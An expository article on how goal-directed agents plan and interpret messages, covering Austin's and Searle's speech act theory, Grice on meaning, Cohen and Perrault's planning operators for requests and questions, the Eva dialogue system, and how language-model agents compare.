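# How goal-directed agents plan, send and interpret messages

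## In what sense is saying something an action?

A goal-directed agent is a system, such as a person, a robot or a computer program, that selects its actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. Sending a message is one action it can take. Philosophers in the English-speaking world began a sustained study of messages as actions in the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists took up their work in the 1970s, when they wanted programs that could talk to people for a purpose. The same ideas are now also relevant to language-model agents, which are goal-directed agents whose actions and messages come from a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text) connected to software tools.

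Suppose an agent wants a door open and a clerk is sitting next to the door. The agent can push the door, say "Please open the door," or remark that the room is hot and wait. Any of these may get the door open, but speaking affects the door only through the clerk, who has to hear the words, interpret them and decide to get up. A theory of speech as action has to explain how much of this the speaker does and how much the clerk does.

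### Words, force and effect

The standard account comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), which grew out of lectures at Harvard in 1955. Austin distinguished three acts in a single utterance. When the agent says "Please open the door," it utters words with a certain sense and reference. "Open" means open, and "the door" refers to this door. Austin called this the locutionary act. In uttering the words, the agent also makes a request. This is the illocutionary act, or in plainer terms the communicative act, which is an action done by sending a message, such as informing, asking, promising or forbidding. By making the request, the agent may also persuade or irritate the clerk, or get the door opened. Austin called these perlocutionary acts, and their result is the effect on the hearer.

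The communicative act needs its own name because the meaning of the words does not determine it. In Austin's example, "It is going to charge," a listener can know exactly which animal the speaker means and still not know whether the speaker is giving a warning or just describing the animal's behavior. The listener does not know the intended force, which is the kind of act the sender means the message to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* shows that different sentences can share the same content but differ in force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" all have the content that the door is shut, but a speaker uses the first to ask a question, the second to give an order and the third to make a statement.

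Austin offered a rough test for telling force from effect. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that…", but nobody can convince anyone by saying "I convince you that…". The test is imperfect. Sadock points out in *Speech Acts* that threatening looks like a communicative act, yet nobody threatens a student by saying "I threaten you with a failing grade." The test also doesn't settle whether someone who says "The bull is about to charge" has warned the hearer or made an assertion that happened to alarm them.

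The speaker doesn't control the effect on the hearer, because that effect depends on a further act by the hearer. Once the clerk understands that the agent is asking for the door to be open, the agent has made its request, even if the clerk refuses. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, make the same point about assertion: an audience may recognise an assertion for what it is and remain unconvinced. Austin noticed the difference in how people report orders. "I ordered him and he obeyed" reports an order and then the hearer's obedience, while "I got him to obey" credits the speaker with the result and suggests that the speaker used something besides the order, such as an inducement.

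The communicative act also depends partly on the audience. Austin held that a speaker has warned an audience only if the audience hears the words and takes them in the right sense, a condition he called uptake. If the clerk is wearing headphones and doesn't hear the agent, the agent has only tried to make a request. To get the door open, the agent needs the clerk to cooperate as well as understand.

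Pushing can fail too, since a stuck door stops the agent just as an unwilling clerk does. Austin granted that actions of every sort can fail, and that people also name physical actions by their consequences: the same man moved his finger, pulled the trigger and shot the donkey. But he thought that speech has a regular break where the saying stops and effects of another sort begin, and that words influence people in a different sense of "cause" from the one in which pressure moves an object. This seems right, because unlike a stuck door, the clerk may have reasons for refusing, and the agent may be able to change them by talking.

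### What it takes to make a request

Communicative acts can go wrong in more than one way. Some misfire, meaning that the act is not performed at all. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship and announces its name has not named the ship. Others are what Austin called abuses. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise, but an insincere one.

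Austin's student John Searle turned such observations into explicit conditions in 1969, and Cohen and Perrault set them out for requests. The content condition is that a request must describe a future act of the hearer, so the agent can ask the clerk to open the door but not to have opened it yesterday. The preparatory conditions are that the clerk is able to open the door, that the agent believes this, and that it is not obvious to both of them that the clerk would open it anyway. The sincerity condition is that the agent wants the clerk to open it. The essential condition is that the request counts as an attempt to get the clerk to open it. Searle also assumed that the parties can speak and hear and are not joking, and that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise the attempt.

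Some of these conditions are not specific to language. Searle said so of the requirement that it not be obvious the hearer will do the act anyway, and Cohen and Perrault showed how this requirement arises. They treated requests as steps in a plan, alongside physical actions, and a planner has no reason to include a step whose result it expects anyway. An agent does not ask a clerk to open a door if the clerk is already reaching for the handle, for the same reason that it does not push a door that is already swinging open. Cohen and Perrault also dropped the requirement that the hearer actually be able to do the act, because the choice to ask depends on what the speaker believes. An agent that wrongly thinks the clerk has the key may still sensibly ask. Some of the rules for requests are therefore rules for sensible action in general, which is perhaps the best evidence that "saying is doing"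 is more than a figure of speech.

### Searle's five classes

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), Searle sorts communicative acts into five classes, mainly by their point, the mental state they express and their direction of fit. He explains direction of fit with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. The two lists end up identical. But suppose the man has bought pork chops and both lists say bacon. The detective can correct the mistake by changing his list, because his words are meant to fit the world, but the shopper cannot, because he is meant to make the world fit the words.

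| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Commit the speaker to something's being true | Words to world | Belief | "The door on level 2 is unlocked." |
| Directives | Try to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Want | "Please open the door." |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to a future act | World to words | Intention | "I will lock the door at six." |
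| Expressives | Express a state about something already taken as true | None | Varies: regret, gratitude | "I'm sorry I left the door open." |
| Declarations | Make something so by declaring it | Both | None | "I hereby revoke your access to this door." |

Later writers usually call the representatives "assertives". Questions are directives, since the speaker is trying to get the hearer to answer. Searle wanted to merge directives with commissives because they share a direction of fit. He kept them separate because a promise puts the speaker under an obligation, and he found no convincing way to show that a request does the same to the hearer.

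An act expresses its state whether or not the speaker is in that state. An insincere apology still expresses regret. This is convenient when the speaker is a machine, because one can classify "I'm sorry I left the door open" as an apology in form without settling whether the agent has any regret to express. (Whether a language model performs such acts at all is a further dispute.)

Declarations usually depend on an institution outside language. "I hereby revoke your access to this door" changes a clerk's access if it comes from the agent that the company has put in charge of badges. If a delivery robot says it, the declaration misfires and the clerk's access stays the same. Some declarations also make factual claims. An umpire who calls a player out may be wrong about what happened, but the player is out unless someone overturns the call. Similarly, an agent with authority to reject expense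 claims may misjudge a claim, but the claim stays rejected unless someone overturns the decision.

### Belief, goal and intention

Searle's conditions mention believing, wanting and intending, and Cohen and Perrault needed versions of these that a program could use. In their system, an agent believes that P when P holds in every possible world compatible with how the agent takes things to be. They admit that this definition is too strong, because such an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never holds contradictory beliefs. A goal is something the agent wants to be true. They ignore the differences between wishing, hoping and desiring, and they leave out any goal that the agent does not believe it has.

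Intending something involves more than wanting it. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of goals that an agent may drop only under certain conditions. Roughly, the agent must believe that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone. If the clerk ignores an agent that intends to get the door open, the agent will try again or go and push the door itself, whereas an agent that merely wanted the door open might give up. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), instead treat intention as irreducible and give it equal standing with belief and desire. In both accounts, it matters how long an intention persists.

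Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. If Bel(X, P) stands for "X believes that P", then the agent's belief that the clerk believes the door is locked is a nested belief:

Bel(agent, Bel(clerk, the door is locked))

The agent can hold this belief while believing that the door is unlocked. Cohen and Perrault count the levels of belief that different exchanges require. To deal with a disagreement, the agent needs the two levels shown here. To lie successfully, it needs three, because it must believe that the clerk believes that the agent believes what it is saying. A clerk who thinks the agent has lied needs four.

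None of this requires a human-like mind. Cohen and Perrault's planner picks actions that produce the goal, brings about whatever those actions require, and finds out what it needs to know. They did not claim that people think this way. Calling a system goal-directed assumes that expected outcomes affect what it does. A spring that pulls a door shut is not goal-directed, because it pulls regardless of the outcome. A goal-directed system need not be conscious or good at reaching its goal. The goal also need not be its own, since an agent often acts on behalf of a principal, meaning a person or organisation.

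A programmer could look up the goal of an older software agent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from a model's training together with prompts, memory and tools. A prompt may state a goal, but an observer has to work out whether the agent is pursuing it, for instance by seeing whether it tries the door handle after a clerk refuses to open the door.

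### Telling someone and merely causing a belief

An agent can change what the clerk believes without telling the clerk anything. If it crosses the floor in wet boots, the clerk will see the footprints and conclude that somebody has come in. Even if the agent leaves the footprints on purpose, it has not told the clerk that somebody has come in. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) tried to say what else telling requires.

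In Grice's own example, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he does not intend the detective to recognise that intention. Perhaps, then, communicating requires intending the audience to recognise the intention, though Grice saw that this is not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to conclude that John is dead, but he has not told her so, because the head would have convinced her whatever he intended. Grice therefore held that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to have an effect on an audience by means of the audience's recognising that intention.

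Grice describes two ways a host might get rid of an avaricious visitor. The host could throw a pound note out of the window, and the visitor would go after the money whether or not he saw through the trick. If the host pointed to the door instead and the visitor left, he would do so partly because he recognised what the host wanted.

When the agent says "It's hot in here", it may expect the clerk to notice the heat and open the door for the clerk's own comfort. In that case, the agent has informed the clerk of something and hopes that the clerk will open the door as a further effect. Grice held that such further effects are not part of what a speaker means. But if the agent means the clerk to see that it wants the door open, and to act on that, it has used the same words to make an indirect request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the hearer must have a feasible way of discerning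 the intention, and it cautions against finding indirect acts everywhere. For example, someone who asks a smoker about plans to quit may be showing a hope without suggesting anything.

A deliberate frown is a harder case. An onlooker concludes that the frowner is displeased whether the frown is spontaneous or put on to convey displeasure. Recognising the intention seems to make no difference, so on Grice's account the deliberate frown should mean nothing. Grice replied that it does make a difference once the onlooker knows the frown is deliberate, because without the thought that the frowner wants to convey displeasure, the onlooker would see only a person pulling a face. This reply works for that onlooker, but less well for one who mistakes the deliberate frown for a spontaneous one. The second onlooker forms the right belief without recognising the intention, so the frowner has caused the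 belief but failed to communicate.

Grice did not suppose that speakers consciously plan all this, and said that he had no wish to fill our talking life with "complicated psychological occurrences". He also required the intended effect to be something within the audience's control, so that recognising the intention gives the audience a reason for the response and not merely a cause of it. If a man blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt would not, on Grice's account, mean anything, because the man cannot control his blushing. The hearer's control over the response to a request is also why, as Austin observed, the speaker cannot control its effect.

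Austin explained communicative acts by convention, and Grice explained them by intention. According to Sadock, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that Austin had generalised from weddings and ship launchings, whereas ordinary remarks depend on intention, as Grice described. Searle answered that Grice had left out the rules of language by which hearers recognise what speakers are doing. Sadock's own examples suggest that neither account is complete. "Hi!" is a greeting by convention, but a host can thank a guest by saying "Oh, I love chocolates", even though no convention of English makes that sentence an act of thanking.

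### People and other agents as listeners

An agent may communicate with people, as it does with the clerk, or with other agents, as it would if a second program took over the door from the clerk. Designers of earlier software agents often gave them formal languages in which each message has a label stating its type, such as "request". Bădică and colleagues describe language-model agents as using natural language both with people and with each other. This makes the agents flexible, but it brings back the ambiguity that designers had tried to avoid by using formal languages.

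The difference between asking for a door to be opened and pushing it open is also less clear when agents talk to each other. If the door program opens the door for every well-formed message, sending one is much like pressing a button, and it does not matter whether the program recognises the sender's intention. If the program instead weighs each message against its own goals, or those of another principal, the sender is making a request, which the program may refuse.

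## How does an agent plan what to say?

An agent that wants a door open has to get from that goal to the words "Please open the door." By the 1970s, computer scientists had written programs that planned sequences of physical actions, such as moving from one place to another. Cohen and Perrault applied the same method to requesting and informing, and a program from Cohen's 1978 doctoral thesis could construct most of the resulting plans. The program chose the type of act and its content, but not the wording.

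### Working backwards from a goal

This kind of planner describes each action with an operator, which lists the action's preconditions (what has to be true beforehand) and its effects (what becomes true afterwards). For example, the precondition of the operator MOVE is that a person is at a starting place, and its effect is that the person is at the destination. Cohen and Perrault also gave every deliberate action a "want" precondition, which requires whoever performs the action to want to perform it.

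An operator lists an action's effects, but not everything the action leaves unchanged. Cohen and Perrault borrowed an assumption from STRIPS, an early planning system by Fikes and Nilsson, that an action changes nothing except its stated effects and whatever follows from them. Without this assumption, the planner would need a separate rule for each thing an action leaves unchanged, such as a rule that telephoning someone does not alter the height of the Eiffel Tower.

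The program builds a plan by backward chaining. It starts from the goal and looks for an operator that has the goal among its effects. Any of that operator's preconditions that do not hold become new goals, and the program looks for operators that achieve those, until it reaches actions it can perform straight away. If the program lacks a fact it needs, finding out the fact becomes a goal too, so it may ask a question before it has finished its plan. Cohen and Perrault also assumed that everyone expects everyone else to plan in this way, which allows a hearer to infer a speaker's plan.

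### Requesting, informing and what the hearer does next

Cohen and Perrault's main operators are below. S is the speaker, H the hearer, A an act by the hearer and P a proposition. Want(S, A) means S wants A to happen, and "H can do A" means the preconditions for H to do A are met.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| REQUEST(S, H, A) | Bel(S, H can do A); Bel(S, Want(S, this request)) | Bel(H, Bel(S, Want(S, A))) |
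| CAUSE-TO-WANT(S, H, A) | Bel(H, Bel(S, Want(S, A))); Bel(H, H can do A) | Bel(H, Want(H, A)) |
| INFORM(S, H, P) | Bel(S, P); Bel(S, Want(S, this informing)) | Bel(H, Bel(S, P)) |
| CONVINCE(S, H, P) | Bel(H, Bel(S, P)) | Bel(H, P) |

Suppose the agent wants the door open and notices that the clerk could open it, since the clerk is standing next to it and it is unlocked. The agent has no reason to think that the clerk already wants to. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make the clerk want to, provided the clerk believes that the agent wants the door open and that opening it is possible. REQUEST produces the belief about what the agent wants. The agent already believes that the clerk can open the door, so it can make the request right away. In Cohen and Perrault's own example, an agent follows the same steps to get a man named John to leave a room.

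The speaker performs only REQUEST and INFORM. CAUSE-TO-WANT and CONVINCE represent what has to happen in the hearer. This preserves Austin's distinction between a communicative act and its effect on the hearer, who remains free to refuse a request or disbelieve a statement. Other early researchers wrote operators that directly changed the hearer's mental state. McEleney (2006), in *Speech act theory*, objects that such operators ignore the hearer's freedom to decide what to believe and do. McEleney thinks even the effects Cohen and Perrault use are too strong, because a hearer who suspects a lie may not accept that the speaker believes P. He proposes abandoning fixed lists of effects.

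Separating the steps also lets one operator serve several purposes. A teacher who asks a pupil for the capital of France wants to find out what the pupil believes, not to be persuaded. A plan for an exam question can therefore use the ordinary informing operators and stop before the convincing step.

An agent can also reach CAUSE-TO-WANT in more than one way. "I want you to open the door" is an INFORM about a want, and it gives the clerk the same belief as a request would. But the speaker could later say, "I simply told you what I wanted, that's all," a defence that is much less plausible after an outright request. The operators in the table don't capture this difference. To fix this, Cohen and Perrault proposed treating a request as a plan that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise, an idea that came from work by Allen and Perrault.

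CAUSE-TO-WANT represents the clerk's decision but doesn't explain it. Under this definition, the clerk wants to open the door as soon as the clerk knows that the agent wants this and that it is possible. Cohen and Perrault say this trivialises the process. CONVINCE is just as crude, because the hearer believes whatever the speaker seems to believe. Cohen and Perrault suggest that a better version would take account of the speaker's reasons and allow a program to plan persuasive arguments.

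### The plan behind "Where is Mary?"

Cohen and Perrault treat a question as a request to inform. Suppose a planner wants to know where Mary is and believes that Joe knows. It cannot plan for Joe to perform INFORM, because it would have to specify the proposition, such as "Mary is in the garden," and that is what it wants to find out.

The planner therefore has to represent the fact that Joe knows something without representing what he knows. Three similar-looking beliefs need to be kept apart:

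- Bel(Joe, Mary is in the garden). The planner can use this only if it already knows where Joe thinks Mary is.
- Bel(Joe, there is a place x where Mary is). This is too weak to make Joe worth asking, because he could believe that Mary is somewhere without having any idea where.
- There is a place x such that Bel(Joe, Mary is at x). This is the one the planner needs. Joe has a particular place in mind, and the planner need not know which.

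An operator that Cohen and Perrault call INFORMREF uses the last of these forms. Its precondition is that there is something the speaker believes to be the answer, and its effect is that there is something the hearer believes the speaker takes to be the answer. It has a partner, CONVINCEREF, for the hearer's accepting the answer. The plan then runs backwards as follows:

1. The planner wants there to be a place where it believes Mary is.
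2. CONVINCEREF, with Joe as speaker and the planner as hearer, would achieve this. It requires there to be a place where the planner believes that Joe believes Mary is.
3. Joe can bring that about by performing INFORMREF. He has to know where Mary is, which the planner already believes, and he has to want to tell the planner, which it does not yet believe.
4. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make Joe want to tell. Joe has to believe that the planner wants him to and that he can. His ability is no obstacle, because in this logic anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it.
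5. REQUEST(planner, Joe, INFORMREF(Joe, planner, Mary's location)) makes Joe believe that the planner wants to be told. The preconditions of this request already hold, so the plan is complete.

In English, the request is "Where is Mary?" A similar operator, INFORMIF, handles yes/no questions such as "Is Mary in the room?" Its precondition is that the speaker either believes the proposition or believes its negation. A planner on the telephone can believe this about someone who can see the room, while having no idea what the person sees. (Whether the answer is worth the trouble of asking is a further matter, which these operators do not address.)

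### "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is"

The planner chose to ask Joe directly. Sometimes it cannot. Suppose that it wants to know where a key is and that Tom knows, but it can speak only to John, who can speak to Tom. It then has to request a request:

REQUEST(planner, John, REQUEST(John, Tom, INFORMREF(Tom, planner, the key's location)))

With the operators in the table, this plan requires the planner to believe too much. Let K be the proposition that Tom knows where the key is. REQUEST requires its speaker to believe that the hearer can do the act, so John's request to Tom requires Bel(John, K). The planner's request to John requires the planner to believe that John can make his request, which means Bel(planner, Bel(John, K)). The planner therefore can't send John with the question unless it already believes that John thinks Tom knows where the key is. People give messages to receptionists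 and children without knowing whether they think the recipient can do what is asked.

Cohen and Perrault attribute the problem to the words "speaker believes" in the precondition, which they had included on the principle that preconditions should describe the speaker's point of view. The precondition of the revised REQUEST is just that H can do A, and that of the revised INFORM is just P. The planner checks both against its own beliefs, no matter who will speak. Both requests in the plan now depend only on K, which the planner believes. Ordinary requests work as before, because the planner is the speaker. INFORMREF and INFORMIF still refer to the speaker's beliefs, because planning for Tom to say where the key is only helps if Tom has some belief about where it is.

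One condition on John, in CAUSE-TO-WANT, remains to be met. He will want to ask Tom only if he believes that he can, and this again requires Bel(John, K). Cohen and Perrault argue that John need not believe K in advance, because he will get the belief from the request itself. Someone who recognises a request also learns that the speaker thinks its preconditions hold, which they call a side effect of the request. When John hears "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is," he gathers that the planner thinks Tom knows, and through CONVINCE he comes to think so too. The belief can pass through any number of go-betweens in this way.

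A relayed message will not always give the last person the belief he needs. Suppose the planner wanted Tom to fetch the key and Tom had no idea where it was. Hearing that other people think he knows would not help him. The planner would have to give John another message to carry, such as "Tell Tom that the key is in the closet."

Cohen and Perrault kept the leftover demand on John because Tom is entitled to assume that John believes what his request takes for granted. If John passes on a request without believing this, Tom can accuse him of insincerity. The demand makes go-betweens responsible for the communicative acts they perform, even when somebody else thought of them.

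### What becomes of Searle's conditions

Cohen and Perrault turned some of Searle's conditions for requests into preconditions and effects. They left out others because planning already enforced them. One of these is the rule about acts that the hearer will obviously do anyway. Another is the rule that a request must concern a future act of the hearer, which is enforced because the planner adds a REQUEST only when its plan contains a step for somebody else to take.

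The sincerity condition for a request is that the speaker wants the act done, which is also the speaker's reason for making the request. For an INFORM, the condition is that the speaker believes P. That belief is a precondition in the plan, but the speaker's reason for informing is to get the hearer to believe P. A speaker can fake wanting the act or believing P. Cohen and Perrault therefore question whether "sincerity condition" refers to one consistent feature of communicative acts.

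They left out Searle's requirement that the speaker intend the hearer to recognise what kind of act the message is. This is a large omission, because that requirement is close to what Grice thought distinguished telling someone something from merely causing them to believe it. They said they would need a better account of how hearers recognise plans before they could add it.

### What the 1979 theory got wrong

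Cohen and Perrault list many defects in their own account. The oddest is that a liar can end up believing the lie. Suppose S tells H that P, knowing that P is false, and H replies that P must be true. S now believes that H believes P, which is all that CONVINCE requires for H to convince S. The planner would not plan a lie with INFORM, since INFORM requires the speaker to believe what it says. But CONVINCE doesn't record where a belief came from, so it can't prevent S from being convinced by its own lie.

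In this theory, an agent asks Joe a question only if it believes that Joe knows the answer, whereas people often ask someone who might know. Fixing this would require degrees of belief, which the system lacks. The operators are also defined on the assumption that actions succeed, although a real speaker has to watch for signs that the hearer understood. Cohen's program could not easily build the plan that sends John to Tom, because it did not account for the changes in belief after each request along the way. The theory has no account of obligation, so it cannot handle promises.

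Cohen and Perrault could find these serious gaps because they had set a test. Given a set of beliefs and goals, the operators should produce plans for all the communicative acts appropriate in that situation, and no others. INFORM failed the test when they tried to build questions from it, and REQUEST failed when they tried to send a request through John.

### Does a planner need an operator for requesting?

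In *Speech Acts and Rationality* (1985), Cohen and Levesque argued that a theory of communication need not treat requests as basic. Dialogue systems of the time had to identify which communicative act a user had performed before they could respond. Cohen and Levesque thought this step was redundant because the systems' other operators supported all the same inferences. They set out to derive requests from general principles about beliefs, goals and actions, and from an account of what happens when someone utters an imperative sentence.

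Two of their notions are important here. A persistent goal is the kind on which they later based their definition of intention, one that an agent keeps until it thinks it has succeeded or cannot. Mutual belief means that both parties believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. If the agent has the clerk's attention and says "Open the door," the immediate result is

BMB(clerk, agent, Goal(agent, Bel(clerk, Goal(agent, P-Goal(clerk, the clerk opens the door)))))

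BMB means that the clerk believes the rest to be mutually believed, and P-Goal is a persistent goal. In words, the clerk takes it as understood between them that the agent wants the clerk to think that the agent wants the clerk to take on opening the door. The argument continues:

1. The clerk also takes it as understood that the agent is sincere, so the agent really does want the clerk to take on opening the door.
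2. Everyone is competent at their own basic actions. A clerk who takes on opening the door will eventually open it or conclude that it is impossible. Since it is not impossible, the agent's goal must be that the clerk eventually opens the door.
3. The clerk is helpful, which means that the clerk adopts the goals that the agent has for the clerk's actions, unless they conflict with the clerk's own. The clerk therefore takes on opening the door.
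4. Because the clerk is competent, the door eventually opens.

On this account, "request" names the stretch of argument that ends when the agent's goal is mutually believed, just as mathematicians name a lemma so that they can reuse it without repeating its proof. "Comply" could name the stretch from there to the opening of the door. Different languages, or different agents, could divide the argument at different places.

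The extra layers of belief in the formula matter when someone says "Go jump in the lake." If both parties know that the lake is freezing, both know that the speaker does not want the hearer to jump in. The sincerity assumption fails, so the hearer cannot derive a request. Cohen and Levesque show how the hearer could tell that the speaker is not serious, but not how to work out what the speaker means.

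All this takes a lot of logic. Cohen and Levesque state 29 propositions and 13 definitions, and the agents they describe believe every consequence of their beliefs. One proposition addresses a puzzle by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in which Little Nell is tied to a railway track and her rescuer plans to save her eventually. If it is already true that she will eventually be saved, the rescuer's goal seems to have been met, and he may never untie her. Cohen and Levesque had to add a rule to make agents act on such goals.

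They present the logic as a description of an agent, not as a procedure for an agent to follow. They also concede that, because their proofs are so complex, recognising requests as such would probably still be useful. A program could try its stored lemmas first and reason from scratch only when none applied. So a designer may reasonably keep a REQUEST operator for speed, even if it is not basic.

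The derivation still improves on CAUSE-TO-WANT because it specifies the conditions under which the hearer will go along: the hearer is helpful and has no conflicting goal. But Cohen and Levesque assume that the hearer is helpful and stays helpful after hearing the imperative, so their theorem doesn't cover a clerk who resents being ordered about.

### Systems that plan their side of a conversation

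Researchers later built working systems on these ideas. Mannekote (2023), in *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration*, traces a line of plan-based systems that includes TRAINS and TRIPS, from James Allen's group, and a system that helped coordinate forest-fire operations. Chu-Carroll and Carberry, in *Collaborative Response Generation in Planning Dialogues*, addressed disagreement between two parties planning together, a problem that does not arise with Cohen and Perrault's cooperative hearers. In their model, each side evaluates the other's proposals and may suggest changes. Most dialogue systems did not take this plan-based approach, however. Allen, Teng and Galescu (2013), in *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving*, complained that existing models could manage only simple tasks such as making a reservation or looking up a bus.

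Cohen (2018) argued that dialogue research should return to plans in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, a paper he called "unapologetically opinionated". He criticized chatbots trained on human conversations, which he thought could imitate a dialogue without taking part in one. One such chatbot said it was a lawyer when asked for its job, then said it was a doctor when asked what it did. He thought the deeper fault of these chatbots was that they had no intentions, so they did not try again when an utterance failed to achieve anything.

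He also criticized slot-filling systems, which collect the details of a booking one by one. A system that asked what time the user wanted to eat could accept "7pm" but typically not "not before 7pm." These systems also could not offer help beyond answering the question. If someone asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing, a cooperative assistant will mention that the showing is sold out, if it knows, and may offer tickets at another cinema.

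Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, describe a system that works the way Cohen had called for. In their main example, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user may want a vaccination, confirms this, and looks for obstacles. The pharmacy must have vaccine in stock. Eva does not know whether it does but believes the pharmacy knows, so it asks the pharmacy. The user must also be eligible, which depends on age and sometimes occupation, so Eva asks the user, "How old are you?" These questions came from unmet preconditions, as "Where is Mary?" did, not from a script that listed them in this order.

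Eva also treats effects differently from the 1979 operators. The effect of its INFORM is that the listener believes P, with no separate CONVINCE. But Eva does not assume that speaking achieves this effect. At first, the listener learns only that the speaker wants it. The speaker uses a separate operator, ASSERT, only to show the listener what the speaker believes.

When the user replies "Why do you ask?", Eva can look up the answer in its plan. The goal directly above the question is for Eva to know the user's age, which would be a useless explanation. The top goal is for the user to get vaccinated, which the user already knows. Eva picks the lowest goal that the user doesn't know about, and says that it needs to determine whether the user is eligible. Then it asks for the user's age again, because it still has the goal of finding out.

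This explanation cites the plan that actually produced the question, so it is more than a plausible story. But somebody has to write the rules and actions for every new field Eva works in, and Cohen and Galescu say that developers most need a tool for this. They also leave open how to combine probabilities with beliefs about other people's beliefs and goals. When Eva has several things to say at once, it follows a fixed order, with expressions of rapport first and a single question or request last.

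### Choosing messages without operators

Language-model agents don't need a REQUEST operator. The model receives text that may include its principal's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of its tools and the results of earlier actions. It computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process can produce a message to a clerk in the same way as a command to unlock a door. The model's tendencies come from predicting large amounts of human writing and from further training that makes outputs more likely if they earned good ratings or completed a task. Many models used in 2025 and 2026 also write out some reasoning before they act. An agent might write that Tom probably knows where the key is and that John can reach him, and then send John a message.

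Such an agent can therefore have a plan, and it may follow the plan closely. It can also do much of what Cohen found lacking in the chatbots of 2018. If nobody answers its first message, it can send a reminder or try someone else, and it can handle a constraint such as "not before 7pm". According to Mannekote, the main attraction of neural networks for this purpose is that they learn from examples how to conduct a dialogue, so developers do not have to write the strategies by hand. Language models also choose the wording, which Cohen and Perrault's 1979 theory left out, and can write promises and warnings, for which the theory had no operators.

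A designer can check less about why a language model sent a message than about why a planner did. A planner with Cohen and Perrault's operators cannot ask Joe where Mary is unless it contains the belief that Joe knows. A language model may ask Joe for that reason, or because similar questions often follow similar text, and the message looks the same either way. If someone asks the model why it asked, it generates an answer by the same process that produced the question. The answer may be correct, but the model does not read it from a plan that necessarily determined the question. The model's written reasoning helps a designer check only to the extent that it guided the message.

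Cohen and Galescu also doubted in 2023 that large language models could reason at all. The models' progress since then has made that doubt outdated, but it is still unclear whether anyone can inspect the reasons for a particular message. Lorini's *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication* (2024) argues that agents need explicit logical reasoning and planning to communicate intentionally and explain themselves. It lists combining these with machine learning as an open challenge.

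Eva is already one such combination. *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar, records Cohen's proposal to have neural networks translate sentences into logical formulas and a planner decide how to respond. In Eva, a language model called XLM-RoBERTa, further trained for the task, translates the sentences. The planner works on the formulas, and another neural network turns its stilted output into fluent sentences. Cohen, Galescu and Shvo presented the continuing work in a journal article, *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems* (December 2025).

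This division of labour lets the system word its messages flexibly while people can still inspect its reasons for sending them. But the planner depends on the translator's output. If the translator mistakes a question about opening hours for a request to book an appointment, Eva may plan sensible steps towards something the user never wanted. And if a user asks for help with a task that Eva's developers have not described, Eva has no actions from which to build a plan, even if the translation is accurate.

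## How does an agent work out what another party means?

A diner who says "Can you reach the salt?" is asking a yes/no question but also making an indirect request, so a neighbour who answers "Yes" and carries on eating has misunderstood. The planners of the 1970s worked from a goal to a communicative act, whereas a hearer has to work from the words back to the goal. The form of the sentence is a poor guide to that goal. "I want the salt," "Is the salt near you?" and "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt" can all be requests for the salt, but in other settings a speaker can mean each of them literally.

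One way to interpret indirect requests is to use a list of conventions. Gordon and Lakoff proposed that a speaker can make a request by stating or asking about one of the conditions for making it sincerely, such as the hearer's ability to do the act. In 1980, Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, objected that these rules don't cover "Is the salt near you?" The rules also fail to explain why "Do you want to pass the salt?" can be a request when "Does he want to pass the salt?" cannot. Perrault and Allen argue that an answer about him brings the speaker no closer to getting the salt from the hearer. In their view, hearers understand indirect requests by working out what other people are trying to do, an ability they need anyway.

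### Inferring the plan behind a question

Plan recognition means inferring the goal and plan behind an observed action, including an utterance. Perrault and Allen got their inference rules by reversing the rules for building plans. Three of them do most of the work here:

- **Action to effect:** if someone wants an action done, they plausibly want its effects.
- **Precondition to action:** if someone wants a precondition of an action to hold, they plausibly want the action done.
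- **Know-positive:** if someone wants to know whether P is true, they plausibly want P to be true.

The neighbour also needs to know that reaching for the salt results in having it, and that passing the salt requires having it. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The diner wants the neighbour to say whether the neighbour can reach the salt. This is the literal question.
2. An answer would let the diner know whether the neighbour can reach it, so the diner wants to know that (action to effect).
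3. The diner wants the neighbour to be able to reach it (know-positive).
4. The diner wants the neighbour to reach it (precondition to action).
5. The diner wants the neighbour to have it (action to effect).
6. The diner wants the neighbour to pass it (precondition to action).

A speaker makes a request by getting the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants them to do something. If a diner's neighbour recognises that the diner wants them to pass the salt, the neighbour can conclude that the diner has asked for it.

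None of these steps is a valid deduction. For example, someone who asks whether a train is late usually hopes that it isn't, and Perrault and Allen have a "know-negative" rule for such cases. Because the steps can lead to wrong conclusions, their program rates the candidate plans. It lowers a plan's rating if the plan includes an action that the agent cannot do or one whose effects already hold. If the diner can see that the salt is within the neighbour's reach, a plan that stops at step 2 would only tell the diner something they already know, so the neighbour should continue inferring past that step.

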